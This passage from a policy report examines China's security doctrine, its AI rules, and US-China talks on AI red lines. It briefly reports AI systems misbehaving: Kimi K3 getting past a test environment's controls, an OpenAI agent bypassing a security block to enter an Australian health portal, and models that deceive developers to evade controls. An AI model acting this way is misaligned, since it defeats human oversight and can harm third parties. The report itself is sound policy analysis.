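Shanghai AI Laboratory's own tests had broadly similar results, but both of Remler's findings mostly concern older models. His claim that R1 matched the two American models in technical ability is also hard to accept. He says elsewhere that R1 needed human guidance for complex attacks, and he titles his chart of hacking scores "A Widening Cyber Gap". His summary and main text also give different lists of the seven leading Chinese developers, with Baidu in one and ByteDance in the other.

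In June 2026, Remler expected Chinese models to match the abilities of a mid-level hacker sometime that year. Z.ai's brief delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights in August suggests he was about right. The delay is also slight evidence against his broader view, since no rule required it.

Much of the report concerns who will use Chinese AI. Remler cites procurement records that suggest some Chinese military units have begun using models from Alibaba and DeepSeek for intelligence work, and a Beihang University patent filing on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms make decisions. Western frontier policies do little about the dangers of military use, whether in China or the United States. A model can meet every threshold in the EU Code and still help an army choose targets. Remler mentions reports that the American military used Claude to help choose targets against Iran in 2026.

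He largely sets aside uncontrolled behaviour by AI because it may not be unique to Chinese systems, so his evidence cannot settle whether Beijing takes loss of control seriously. Like the researchers he criticises, he would judge models by what they can do and not by how far they trail their rivals. He wants the US Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. By June the department had published three in all, after long delays.

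His account of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, also points to a possible gap in the Western laws. If Chinese companies can copy abilities this way without the computing power used to develop them, a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training will miss some of the models he worries about most.

### Similar words, different duties

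China and the EU both require companies to test their models before release. Chinese tests check how acceptable a chatbot's answers are, while the EU Code requires skilled people to try to find out how much damage the model could do.

The term "bottom line" is used just as loosely. Zhao reports that at Wuzhen, Fang Rong, the chair of the telecoms company ZTE, spoke of holding the safety bottom line through data security, network protection and AI ethics. These are sensible precautions for a company that sells network equipment, but they have little to do with the worst case that worries Zeng or that the EU Code addresses.

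"Loss of control", which Xi used about AI in a July 2026 speech, is the hardest phrase to interpret. In a *Forum* on the speech published by DigiChina, a Stanford project, specialists doubted that it showed China's leaders worrying about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) likewise reported that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Still, Xi distinguished risks inherent in AI from those that follow from its use, which hints that the leaders may be worried about alignment. California law gives the phrase a more specific meaning by naming an event that developers must report, which no Chinese rule does. They must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows that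 catastrophe has become materially more likely.

Chinese and Western officials also mean different things by incident reporting. The Western laws require developers to report incidents to governments. In an interview with Guangming Online at Wuzhen, Zeng proposed that governments also warn companies about hazards, as a public service, and that countries tell each other about serious incidents so that the same failure does not recur elsewhere. He said research had shown that a model can be made very safe without a real loss of ability, so companies need not expect this to slow them down. But California's law and the EU Code do not require anyone to warn Beijing, and China's regulation on software flaws bars Chinese companies from telling any organisation abroad, other than the product's maker, about an undisclosed flaw.

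## Does the doctrine drive Chinese AI policy or only describe it?

Chinese officials can quote the doctrine in a rule they would have written anyway, so a quotation is weak evidence of influence. A better test is whether the rule would have been different if Xi had never announced the holistic outlook or told officials to practise bottom-line thinking. A rule passes only if it contains a clause, a deadline or an order of priorities that other motives would not have produced.

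Nobody can test what Chinese AI policy would look like without the doctrine, and Chinese ministries rarely publish their drafting records. Outsiders mostly have to infer the doctrine's influence from who asked for a change, when they asked and what changed. They also have to separate its effects from older habits. The Party controlled newspapers and broadcasting for decades before 2014, so a ban on subversive chatbot answers fits the doctrine's emphasis on political security but would very probably exist without it.

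### How AI rules get made

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment traced clauses in finished Chinese AI rules back to the people who first proposed them. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), he describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, a real-world event calls for a response. Second, Xi's priorities and Party ideology shape how officials understand the problem. Third, scholars, journalists and companies argue about solutions. Fourth, ministries write the text. In practice, ideas move back and forth between the layers.

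According to Sheehan, Xi played a smaller part in shaping China's AI rules than many foreigners assume. Xi's 2018 demand for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI set a direction. He managed the details of China's zero-Covid policy, but Sheehan found no sign that he did the same with the AI rules. State media did not describe him as directing them, and many provisions came from think tanks and academics.

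Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, shows that Party concerns, public anger and companies can all shape AI rules. The 2022 algorithm rules began with the Party's worry that Toutiao, a news app that picks stories by algorithm, was weakening Party control over what people read. Then in 2020 a magazine article described how delivery apps pushed food couriers into dangerous riding. The public was furious, and within about a year regulators had added protections for workers scheduled by algorithms. In a separate set of rules, Tencent got officials to use the term "deep synthesis", which is blander than "deepfakes".

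The Toutiao clauses fit the doctrine well, but the courier clauses owe more to a journalist than to the doctrine. Sheehan ranks information control as the main motive for the rules, then AI's effects on people's lives, then leadership in the technology. But his studies cover rules from 2021 to 2023, before Xi gave a major speech on AI risk, so they may understate Xi's role today.

Besides the doctrine, at least five things could explain a Chinese decision on AI: the drive for growth and wide adoption, competition with the United States, rivalry between ministries, ideas borrowed from abroad, and reactions to particular events or models. A history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) combines the first two into a cycle in which leaders loosen controls to help companies grow when they feel technologically weak and tighten them again when they feel strong.

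### The generative AI rules of 2023

The CAC published its draft rules on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and took comments until 10 May. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. The draft was much stricter than the binding text that followed in July.

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
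|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | Must be true and accurate | Take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Take effective measures to improve them |
| Security assessment | Every public service | Services that can sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Illegal answers | Retrain the model within three months | Stop, retrain and report, with no deadline |
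| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No specific ban |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set none | No fines of its own |
| Subversion and separatism | Banned | Still banned, along with harm to the nation's image |
| Words of the doctrine | None | "Equal emphasis on development and security" |

The doctrine's wording therefore entered the text as the rule became looser. The CAC's draft doesn't mention bottom lines, red lines, the holistic outlook or the balance between development and security. The final text includes the balance in Article 3 and adds national security to the purposes in Article 1. Even this wording may have come from outside the doctrine, since PwC (2023) traces the rules in Article 3 to China's law on scientific and technological progress.

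Growth and competition explain the loosening better. According to the Carnegie Endowment's history, the economy had grown by only 3.1 per cent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023. American chip controls, imposed in October 2022, looked as if they might cripple Chinese AI. Scholars held roundtables and suggested softer wording, while Baidu, which had just released a chatbot to a limited number of users, lobbied quietly. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, by Sun and Zeng, also lists Xiaomi, SenseTime and research institutes linked to the industry ministry among those whose comments seem to have shaped the final rules. Bloomberg News' *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023) connected the changes to China's need to compete for leadership in AI.

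The timing suggests the same conclusion. On 28 April, during the comment period, the Politburo called for attention to general AI and a good environment for innovation. The CAC approved the final measures internally on 23 May. A week later Xi's National Security Commission told officials to apply bottom-line thinking to security in general and improve the governance of AI. Other ministries still had about six weeks to ask for stricter wording, but the published text was looser than the draft.

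Rivalry between ministries probably played some part. Six more agencies signed the final rules, but that alone proves little, because the CAC had also issued its two earlier AI drafts alone and then brought in other ministries. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had signed neither earlier rule, but it signed this time, second after the CAC. In China, the order of signatures is a sign of influence. But the commission's involvement may have resulted from the turn towards growth rather than caused it. There is little evidence that foreign rules mattered, and ChatGPT better explains why the CAC wrote new rules so quickly than why it then softened them.

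The best evidence that the doctrine drives policy is the rules that officials did not loosen. They gave companies more room on accuracy, profiling and deadlines, but kept the bans on subversion and separatism. They also kept the security assessment for services that can mobilise people, which is a test of political effect. One would expect these choices from officials who put political security first, but also from censors who did not know about the holistic outlook.

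The doctrine did help the critics make their case. Zhang Linghan, a prominent legal scholar, titled an analysis of the rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Using a Party phrase let Zhang argue for lighter regulation without seeming to neglect security.

### The retreat from an AI law

The cabinet put a draft AI law on its legislative agenda on 31 May 2023, according to Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023). The National Security Commission had met the day before, and Premier Li Qiang both led the cabinet and served as a deputy chair of the commission. One day is too short for the meeting to have caused the entry, but the same concerns may have prompted both.

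If the doctrine decided such matters, the AI law should have gained momentum after 25 April 2025, when Xi told the Politburo to speed up work on AI laws. The cabinet published its annual agenda on 14 May, and Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) reported that the law had not moved up the list of priorities. By then the cabinet was promising legislation for AI's "healthy development" and no longer listed a draft AI law by name. Officials could still claim to be following Xi's instruction, because he had not asked for a single comprehensive law and the legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law that October.

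In March 2025, MLex linked the legislature's caution to companies' calls for growth and to technological rivalry with the United States. A contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* writes that the Chinese state often tolerates uncertainty and puts off sweeping legislation until problems are widespread and politically important. It let the early internet industry grow this way, and it has treated generative AI similarly. Waiting for visible problems is close to the opposite of bottom-line thinking.

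The cycle of weakness and strength fits this decision less well. DeepSeek's R1 model had made Chinese leaders more confident by early 2025, which should have led to tighter control. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the economy was still weak, so for the first time since 2017, confidence favored tighter control while growth favored looser control. That is plausible, but it means the theory could have explained either outcome.

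Foreign ideas better explain why China planned a comprehensive AI law than why it backed away from one. Sheehan found that Chinese analysts had hoped to learn from the EU's AI Act, which covers many uses of AI in one law. A comprehensive law would have forced the ministries to settle which of them was in charge. That is a reason to expect delay, but there is no good public evidence that any ministry blocked the law.

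Support for an AI law continued. In June 2025, Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* noted a front-page report in Legal Daily on members of the legislature who wanted one. In May 2026, the cabinet promised to accelerate comprehensive legislation, a month after the American company Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Mythos may not explain the change, because the legislature's head had already promised more research on such laws in March. The government was also still pursuing growth. In February, Li Qiang had called for a comprehensive push in AI innovation and use, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026).

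Other fields on the Party's security list have had their own laws for years. Legislators began work on a biosecurity law in 2019, and the pandemic made it urgent. Xi placed biosecurity in the national security system in February 2020, and the legislature passed the law that October. Being on the list may therefore help a law pass, but it doesn't determine when it passes.

### How loss of control entered official guidance

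The idea that AI might escape human control reached official guidance through experts rather than top leaders. An expert committee connected to the science ministry wrote in September 2021 that humans should keep control of AI. After ChatGPT, senior academics close to the government began to discuss catastrophic risks, and Chinese representatives attended the first international AI safety summit in Britain in November 2023. TC260's first framework described uncontrollable AI in September 2024, almost two years before Xi publicly warned of loss of control in July 2026.

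Given this order, borrowing from abroad best explains the content. The framework's warnings about AI that copies itself and seeks power closely resemble those of Western researchers, with whom Chinese scientists had already signed joint statements. Sheehan and Singer found that the second version acknowledged leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Chinese experts who explained that version to the public, considered the attention to extreme risks one of its most important changes.

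The Party's own priorities probably mattered when the CAC let these fears into a document under its guidance. Borrowing doesn't explain why an agency that had spent most of its history on online content would do so. The Third Plenum had ordered a system for overseeing AI safety two months before the first framework appeared, and a doctrine of preparing for the worst case makes it respectable for officials to write about one. Sheehan and Singer suggest that the worry from foreign laboratories also fitted an old political concern, because AI that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control.

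Economic growth can't explain the doctrine's language, though it may explain why so little of it is binding. Competition with the United States explains some of how China presents the doctrine abroad, such as the English translations. The ministries seem to matter least, since the CAC guided the work throughout.

The events of 2026 may have made the idea more urgent, though they came too late to introduce it. In May the CAC and other agencies listed "operational loss of control" as a risk in guidelines on AI agents, and asked developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Reuters reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. That made it hard for Chinese officials to treat escape as a problem only for American models.

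### Mythos and the officials

Chinese officials worried first about what Americans might do with Mythos. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons ahead of Xi's visit* reported in August 2026 that officials thought such models could be offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic had denied China access for normal purposes. They were preparing countermeasures in case Washington acted first. According to The Next Web, the options included sanctions and putting American AI companies on a restricted list.

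On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security across the board. Chen had earlier written a long tribute to the holistic outlook, and his reasoning fits it because he treats foreign companies' products as a danger to the state. But even without that doctrine, a security minister in any country would worry about a rival's hacking tool that his own experts could not inspect.

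Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, visited Beijing in spring 2026 and met Party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he recalls that they complained first about export controls, then about limits on remote computing and blacklists of Chinese companies, and only afterward asked to talk about managing risk. Beall was arguing that American pressure works, so he had a reason to notice those complaints. Still, the order he describes suggests that rivalry with the United States concerned them more than runaway AI did.

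### How much the doctrine explains

| Explanation | Looser rules, 2023 | Retreat from an AI law, 2025 | Loss of control in guidance, from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and adoption | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Competition with the US | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Rivalry between ministries | Moderate | Possible, little evidence | Weak |
| Foreign ideas | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Events and models | Moderate | Weak | Moderate, mainly in 2026 |
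| The doctrine | Moderate, for what stayed strict | Weak | Moderate |

The doctrine affects priorities most where political security is at stake. It probably makes officials less willing to bargain over political content, and it gives the CAC a strong claim to regulate anything that can mobilise people. The Party sought to control information long before the doctrine existed, so the doctrine more likely strengthened this priority than created it.

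The doctrine's clearest practical contribution is administrative. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires officials to follow the holistic outlook, and both the draft and final generative AI rules rely on that law for some of their penalties. So even the draft, which doesn't quote the doctrine, drew on powers from the security legislation that followed it. The best example of the doctrine's influence may be the decision to add AI to the national emergency plan in February 2025. No AI disaster had forced the government to act, and the decision did nothing for growth. China's emergency system is older than the doctrine, but this use of it fits bottom-line thinking.

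Elsewhere the doctrine is mostly required vocabulary. "Coordinating development and security" could have introduced the strict April 2023 draft as easily as the looser July text. The phrases still affect how people argue, as in Zhang's title, because a proposal is safer to make in the Party's own words.

A binding limit on a dangerous capability would be much stronger evidence that the doctrine drives policy, especially if China adopted it before any disaster and at a real cost to its companies. Economic growth and competition with the United States would both give China reasons not to adopt such a limit, so bottom-line thinking would be one of the few good explanations for adopting it.

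## Which international red lines has China accepted?

China's government has publicly accepted one specific international limit on AI. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials say that in November 2026 Xi accepted a broader limit, on AI in major military operations, but the Chinese report of that meeting does not mention it.

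Chinese scientists have endorsed many more limits, and the government has issued its own proposals for governing AI worldwide. Neither commits China to a red line, because the scientists signed only for themselves and the government can drop its own proposals without breaking a promise to anyone. Outsiders can hold China only to what it has agreed with another government.

### What scientists have signed

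The best-known list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western researchers. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants signed a statement with five red lines. The signatories included Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

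| Red line | No AI system should… | Wording that needs a definition |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | "Explicit approval" |
| Power seeking | Act to increase its power and influence unduly | "Unduly" |
| Weapons | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | "Substantially" |
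| Cyberattacks | Carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | "Serious" |
| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines | "Consistently" |

Testing for the other four red lines depends on the one against deception, because a model that could hide its abilities might pass every test. The red line on self-improvement has become harder to apply since 2024 because developers now use AI for much of the work of building its successors. It is unclear from the statement whether a manager's general permission counts as explicit approval for each improvement.

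The scientists also recommended ways to enforce the lines. They wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain level of computing power or ability, and developers to prove that their systems would not cross a line. Under their proposal, a country whose rules fell short of a common standard could lose access to world markets. Six months later, TC260 proposed similar registration in its first framework. Both were drawing on ideas that many researchers shared by then, so the similarity does not show that the scientists persuaded the committee.

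In July 2025 another meeting in the series, held in Shanghai, called for red lines that countries could verify. The participants wanted the lines to cover AI systems' behavior, taking into account both what the systems can do and what they tend to do. Fudan University's self-replication experiment had tested only whether AI systems could copy themselves.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, during the annual meeting of the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines with robust enforcement. The Chinese signatories included Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu. The organisers gave examples of possible red lines, including mass surveillance, but left the choice to governments.

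By 5 December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached the requested international agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has set a later target. On 23 November he asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, or by late 2027, Al Jazeera reported.

None of these statements binds the Chinese government. The signatories used "red line" in the technical sense, and any link to the Party's doctrine is an inference. Still, several of the Chinese signatories lead public institutions or advise the state, and they signed the first list in Beijing. The authorities evidently tolerate the idea, but tolerating it falls well short of accepting it.

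### What Beijing has proposed on its own

Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a few weeks before the first international AI safety summit. In it, the government called for AI to remain under human control at all times and for a system for testing and assessing AI by level of risk. It wanted countries to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI, and major powers to be prudent about military AI. It also opposed technological monopolies and "exclusive groups", and supported talks at the UN on an international body to govern AI.

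The initiative calls for equal emphasis on development and security but sets no red lines for AI. The closest it comes is a demand for human control, which it does not define. Xi repeated that demand in July 2026, also without defining it.

Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published a plan for winning the AI race. Its 13 points cover safety, computing power, data, open source, energy use, standards and help for poorer countries. The Chinese plan proposes grading risks, testing models and sharing information about threats, but it does not name any capability that developers should not build.

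Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. This proposal has made the most legal progress. In early November 2026 the standing committee of China's legislature ratified an agreement to set up an international AI organisation, presumably this one. Ratification is a firmer commitment than any speech, but the government has promoted the organisation mainly as a way to spread AI's benefits and coordinate rules, so joining it would not mean accepting a limit on AI.

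The government has been more precise about weapons. In UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons in 2022, it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" ones, which it described as weapons that are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout their mission, cannot be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that take them beyond human expectations.

This is a red line in form, because it describes a weapon that nobody may have. But if the ban covers only weapons with all five features, it covers almost nothing. A drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch, for example, would be acceptable. Few generals would want a weapon with all five features anyway, so the ban would barely constrain China.

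### Agreements among many governments

China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit in November 2023. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and agreed to work together on the risks, but they did not prohibit anything.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to setting thresholds. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on identifying when the risks from an advanced model would become severe without safeguards. China took part but did not sign, although the Chinese company Zhipu signed the summit's separate commitments for companies.

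China has also not endorsed two recent international statements on military AI. In September 2024, about 60 countries at a conference in Seoul endorsed a non-binding blueprint for its responsible use, but China did not. At the follow-up conference in Spain in February 2026, 35 countries endorsed a declaration, but neither China nor the United States did.

Neither China nor the United States signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web, the six countries and ten companies that signed promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits. China therefore did not reject a red line by staying out, but it did pass up a chance to share alerts with several countries, about six weeks after agreeing to set up an incident channel with the United States alone.

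Guterres's call is easier for Beijing to support because China has argued for a leading UN role since 2023. Beijing may be less receptive to the independent oversight he also wants, because its own initiative stresses national sovereignty. No framework exists yet for China to accept or refuse, so a warm response would reveal little about what it would agree to.

### The nuclear statement of 2024

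Biden and Xi reached their agreement on nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November 2024. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, quotes its central words in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026): "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese wording, repeated in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme by the state broadcaster CCTV, is 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定 (human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons should be maintained). The two versions agree on who is in control and what they control, and both use "maintain", which implies that humans already have this control.

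Sullivan says the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, though it is hard to imagine a leader arguing for the opposite. By his account, Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and agreeing would set China apart from Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies. Sullivan helped to produce the statement, so he has a reason to stress how hard it was. But China had refused to endorse the wider military blueprint two months earlier, which suggests that its agreement was not at all certain.

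The sentence covers only the final decision, so it does not prevent either country from using AI to watch for incoming missiles, judge whether an alarm is real or recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to act on an AI's mistaken warning would still control the decision, but the AI would have shaped most of it.

The statement is a political commitment, not a treaty, and neither side called it a red line. Biden left office two months later, but in October 2026 CCTV listed the statement among the steps that led to the current talks, which suggests that Beijing still counts it as part of the relationship.

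### From Beijing to Washington

The US and Chinese governments held one official meeting on AI under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, which Sullivan says produced no significant results. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Five days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they had had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), but the spokesperson did not mention any limits.

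In their accounts of the summit, both governments announced a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", but *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) found that they meant different things by it. The White House presented a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the whole relationship.

China and the US held the first AI dialogue of the new series in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry announced it, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials met under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations. That may have been the quickest way to arrange a meeting, but it also puts AI on the same agenda as tariffs, where either side could trade a promise about safety for a concession on something else.

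Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September. According to the official Chinese report, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said the two AI powers should each play to their strengths "rather than guard against each other" (而不是相互设防). He wanted them to prevent AI misuse together and keep AI under human control. In the same report, Trump says AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

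The governments then published separate lists of what they had agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts AI seventh of eight items. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on AI, which are almost identical.

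| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their status | The countries "established" the dialogue | The sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To discuss the risks and benefits of SI | To discuss the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
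| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the name. The Chinese list includes no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. Three days after the list came out, Trump signed an order requiring American agencies to drop the term "artificial intelligence".

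The difference matters less if both governments mean the same technology. But researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. A Chinese official who took the American text literally could conclude that the incident channel covered only such systems, and not an ordinary chatbot that had crashed a hospital network. The Chinese wording avoids this problem.

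Neither list contains a red line. The agreement on incidents is to set up a channel for talking after something has gone wrong. Berkowitz notes that neither government has said publicly which incidents would qualify. Neither has said publicly who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Even the channel's existence is uncertain. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood it was already running. But ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers a 10 November speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still spoke of an agreement to establish it.

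Many people compared the channel between Washington and Beijing to the hotline between Moscow and Washington, a link for encrypted telegrams that opened in August 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline connected the only two governments that could start the war they feared. AI incidents can easily affect other countries, which would not receive warnings through a channel between Washington and Beijing. CCTV reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting medical data got past a security block and entered a portal belonging to an Australian government health institute.

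Some people on the Chinese side want stricter terms. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, cites a source close to the Chinese negotiators. It says time was short in September, so the governments planned to take up specific questions in November. The post proposes that they define a "major risk", decide which model behaviour counts as serious loss of control, and set rules on what each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it fails to do so. These proposals would give the channel some force, but the account cannot commit the government to them.

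### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In September Trump had been reluctant to add new AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen he told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. He said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

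Bessent was more specific in a CNBC interview the next day. He said the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions and called this one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The Chinese record is Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), issued on the day of the meeting. Xi's remarks on AI take up one sentence, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, illegal migration and telecoms fraud. He said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control.

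| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump: both leaders favour them; not defined | Not mentioned |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent: agreed | Not mentioned |
| AI under human control in general | Bessent, before the meeting: a subject for the dialogue | Xi: the two countries should ensure it |
| Cooperation on AI | Trump: both have a strong interest | Trump: should be strengthened, along with farm goods and energy |
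| What the two sides jointly agreed | The two points above | An action plan for the relationship; AI not mentioned |

The evidence for the guardrails and the military agreement therefore comes only from American statements. The Chinese report says that Xi urged human control, but not that both sides accepted it.

Beijing was willing to report the American term "super intelligence" (超级智能) but not to adopt it. In September, Xinhua reported Trump's remarks using 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for AI. In November, it reported that Trump had proposed cooperation on 超级智能, while Xi still said 人工智能.

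Chinese summit reports are short and leave out much of what leaders say, so Xi may have agreed to everything Bessent described, which is consistent with Xi's repeated calls for human control. But when China has accepted something about AI, it has usually said so. It published its own version of the nuclear agreement in 2024 and of the dialogue and incident channel in September 2026. The nuclear sentence also took more than a year to negotiate, so it would be surprising if the leaders had settled a much wider rule in one conversation that also covered Taiwan and trade.

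It is also unclear what the rule would be. In AsiaOne's report, Bessent first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the last would cover the start of a campaign but perhaps none of the decisions that follow.

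"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word in the nuclear statement. CNN reported in September that an intelligence analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified the cargo of a merchant ship. According to CCTV's account of that report, American forces believed the ship was carrying nuclear material and were preparing to board it when an officer checked the intelligence and found that AI had helped to produce it. People were involved at every stage, but they avoided a dangerous mistake only because one of them checked where the information came from.

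A separate promise from September might help more in a case like that. According to Xinhua's list, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The passage does not mention AI, but officers who could reach each other quickly could correct a false alarm whatever its cause.

The next session of the dialogue was due in November. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 24 November Caixin published Gilad Abiri's (2026) *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (what the China–US AI dialogue should discuss next), which argues that the governments should discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. A caption with the article still gave November as the date of the next session. Neither Xinhua's report on Shenzhen nor Bessent's interview afterwards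 mentions a separate meeting of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether one took place.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, the issues left for that meeting include the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. If Beijing also confirmed the military agreement there in its own words, China would have accepted a second international limit on AI.

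## What does the doctrine imply for a red-line agreement?

Bottom-line thinking gives Chinese officials a reason to accept limits on AI, but the holistic national security outlook makes them reluctant to let foreigners check whether China respects those limits. Beijing and Washington could therefore agree fairly easily on a red line that each polices at home, but would struggle to agree on one that requires foreign inspectors. Chinese leaders' main statements on AI do not apply the doctrine to a treaty, so this is an inference from how officials use it elsewhere.

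### What becomes easier and what becomes harder

An official trained in bottom-line thinking can prepare for a disaster without proof that it is likely. Xi ranked risks by how much harm they could do, so a negotiator could defend a limit on self-copying AI even to colleagues who doubt that any AI will escape.

The Chinese state could also impose a limit quickly. The CAC already decides which chatbots may launch, and adding one test to its filing process would cover nearly every public model in the country. An American president who signed the same agreement would probably need Congress to bind private laboratories. China's emergency system, which has covered AI since 2025, gives officials a procedure for handling a foreign warning.

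Inspection is the biggest obstacle to a red-line agreement. Foreign inspectors would want to see a model's weights, its training records and the data centre that runs it, and the Party treats data, networks and AI as security matters. American laboratories would not welcome Chinese inspectors either, so the doctrine adds to a reluctance that would exist without it.

Agreeing on what counts as a threat is also difficult. The Party's list of security fields is long and open-ended, while an agreement needs a short list that both governments interpret the same way. Beijing might want to include AI-generated subversion, which Washington would see as speech. But this obstacle is smaller than it looks, because Beijing could leave subversion out of the agreement and still police it at home.

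The Chinese government treats the right to development as itself a red line, so it would find a limit that slows development harder to accept. It would more readily ban a dangerous act than a level of AI capability that Chinese companies want to sell.

Bottom-line thinking can work against an agreement. A Chinese official who prepares for the worst has to assume the Americans might cheat, and the cautious response is to demand proof of compliance or keep building. American officials can reason the same way about China. Each side might then insist on checks that it would not accept itself.

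### The specification problem

A red line has to be precise enough to enforce and still describe the danger people fear. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, call the conflict between these aims the specification problem. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, about AI that can do AI research. Such an AI might build a better successor, which would build a better one in turn, until people could no longer follow the process. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they were split on whether to draw red lines against it.

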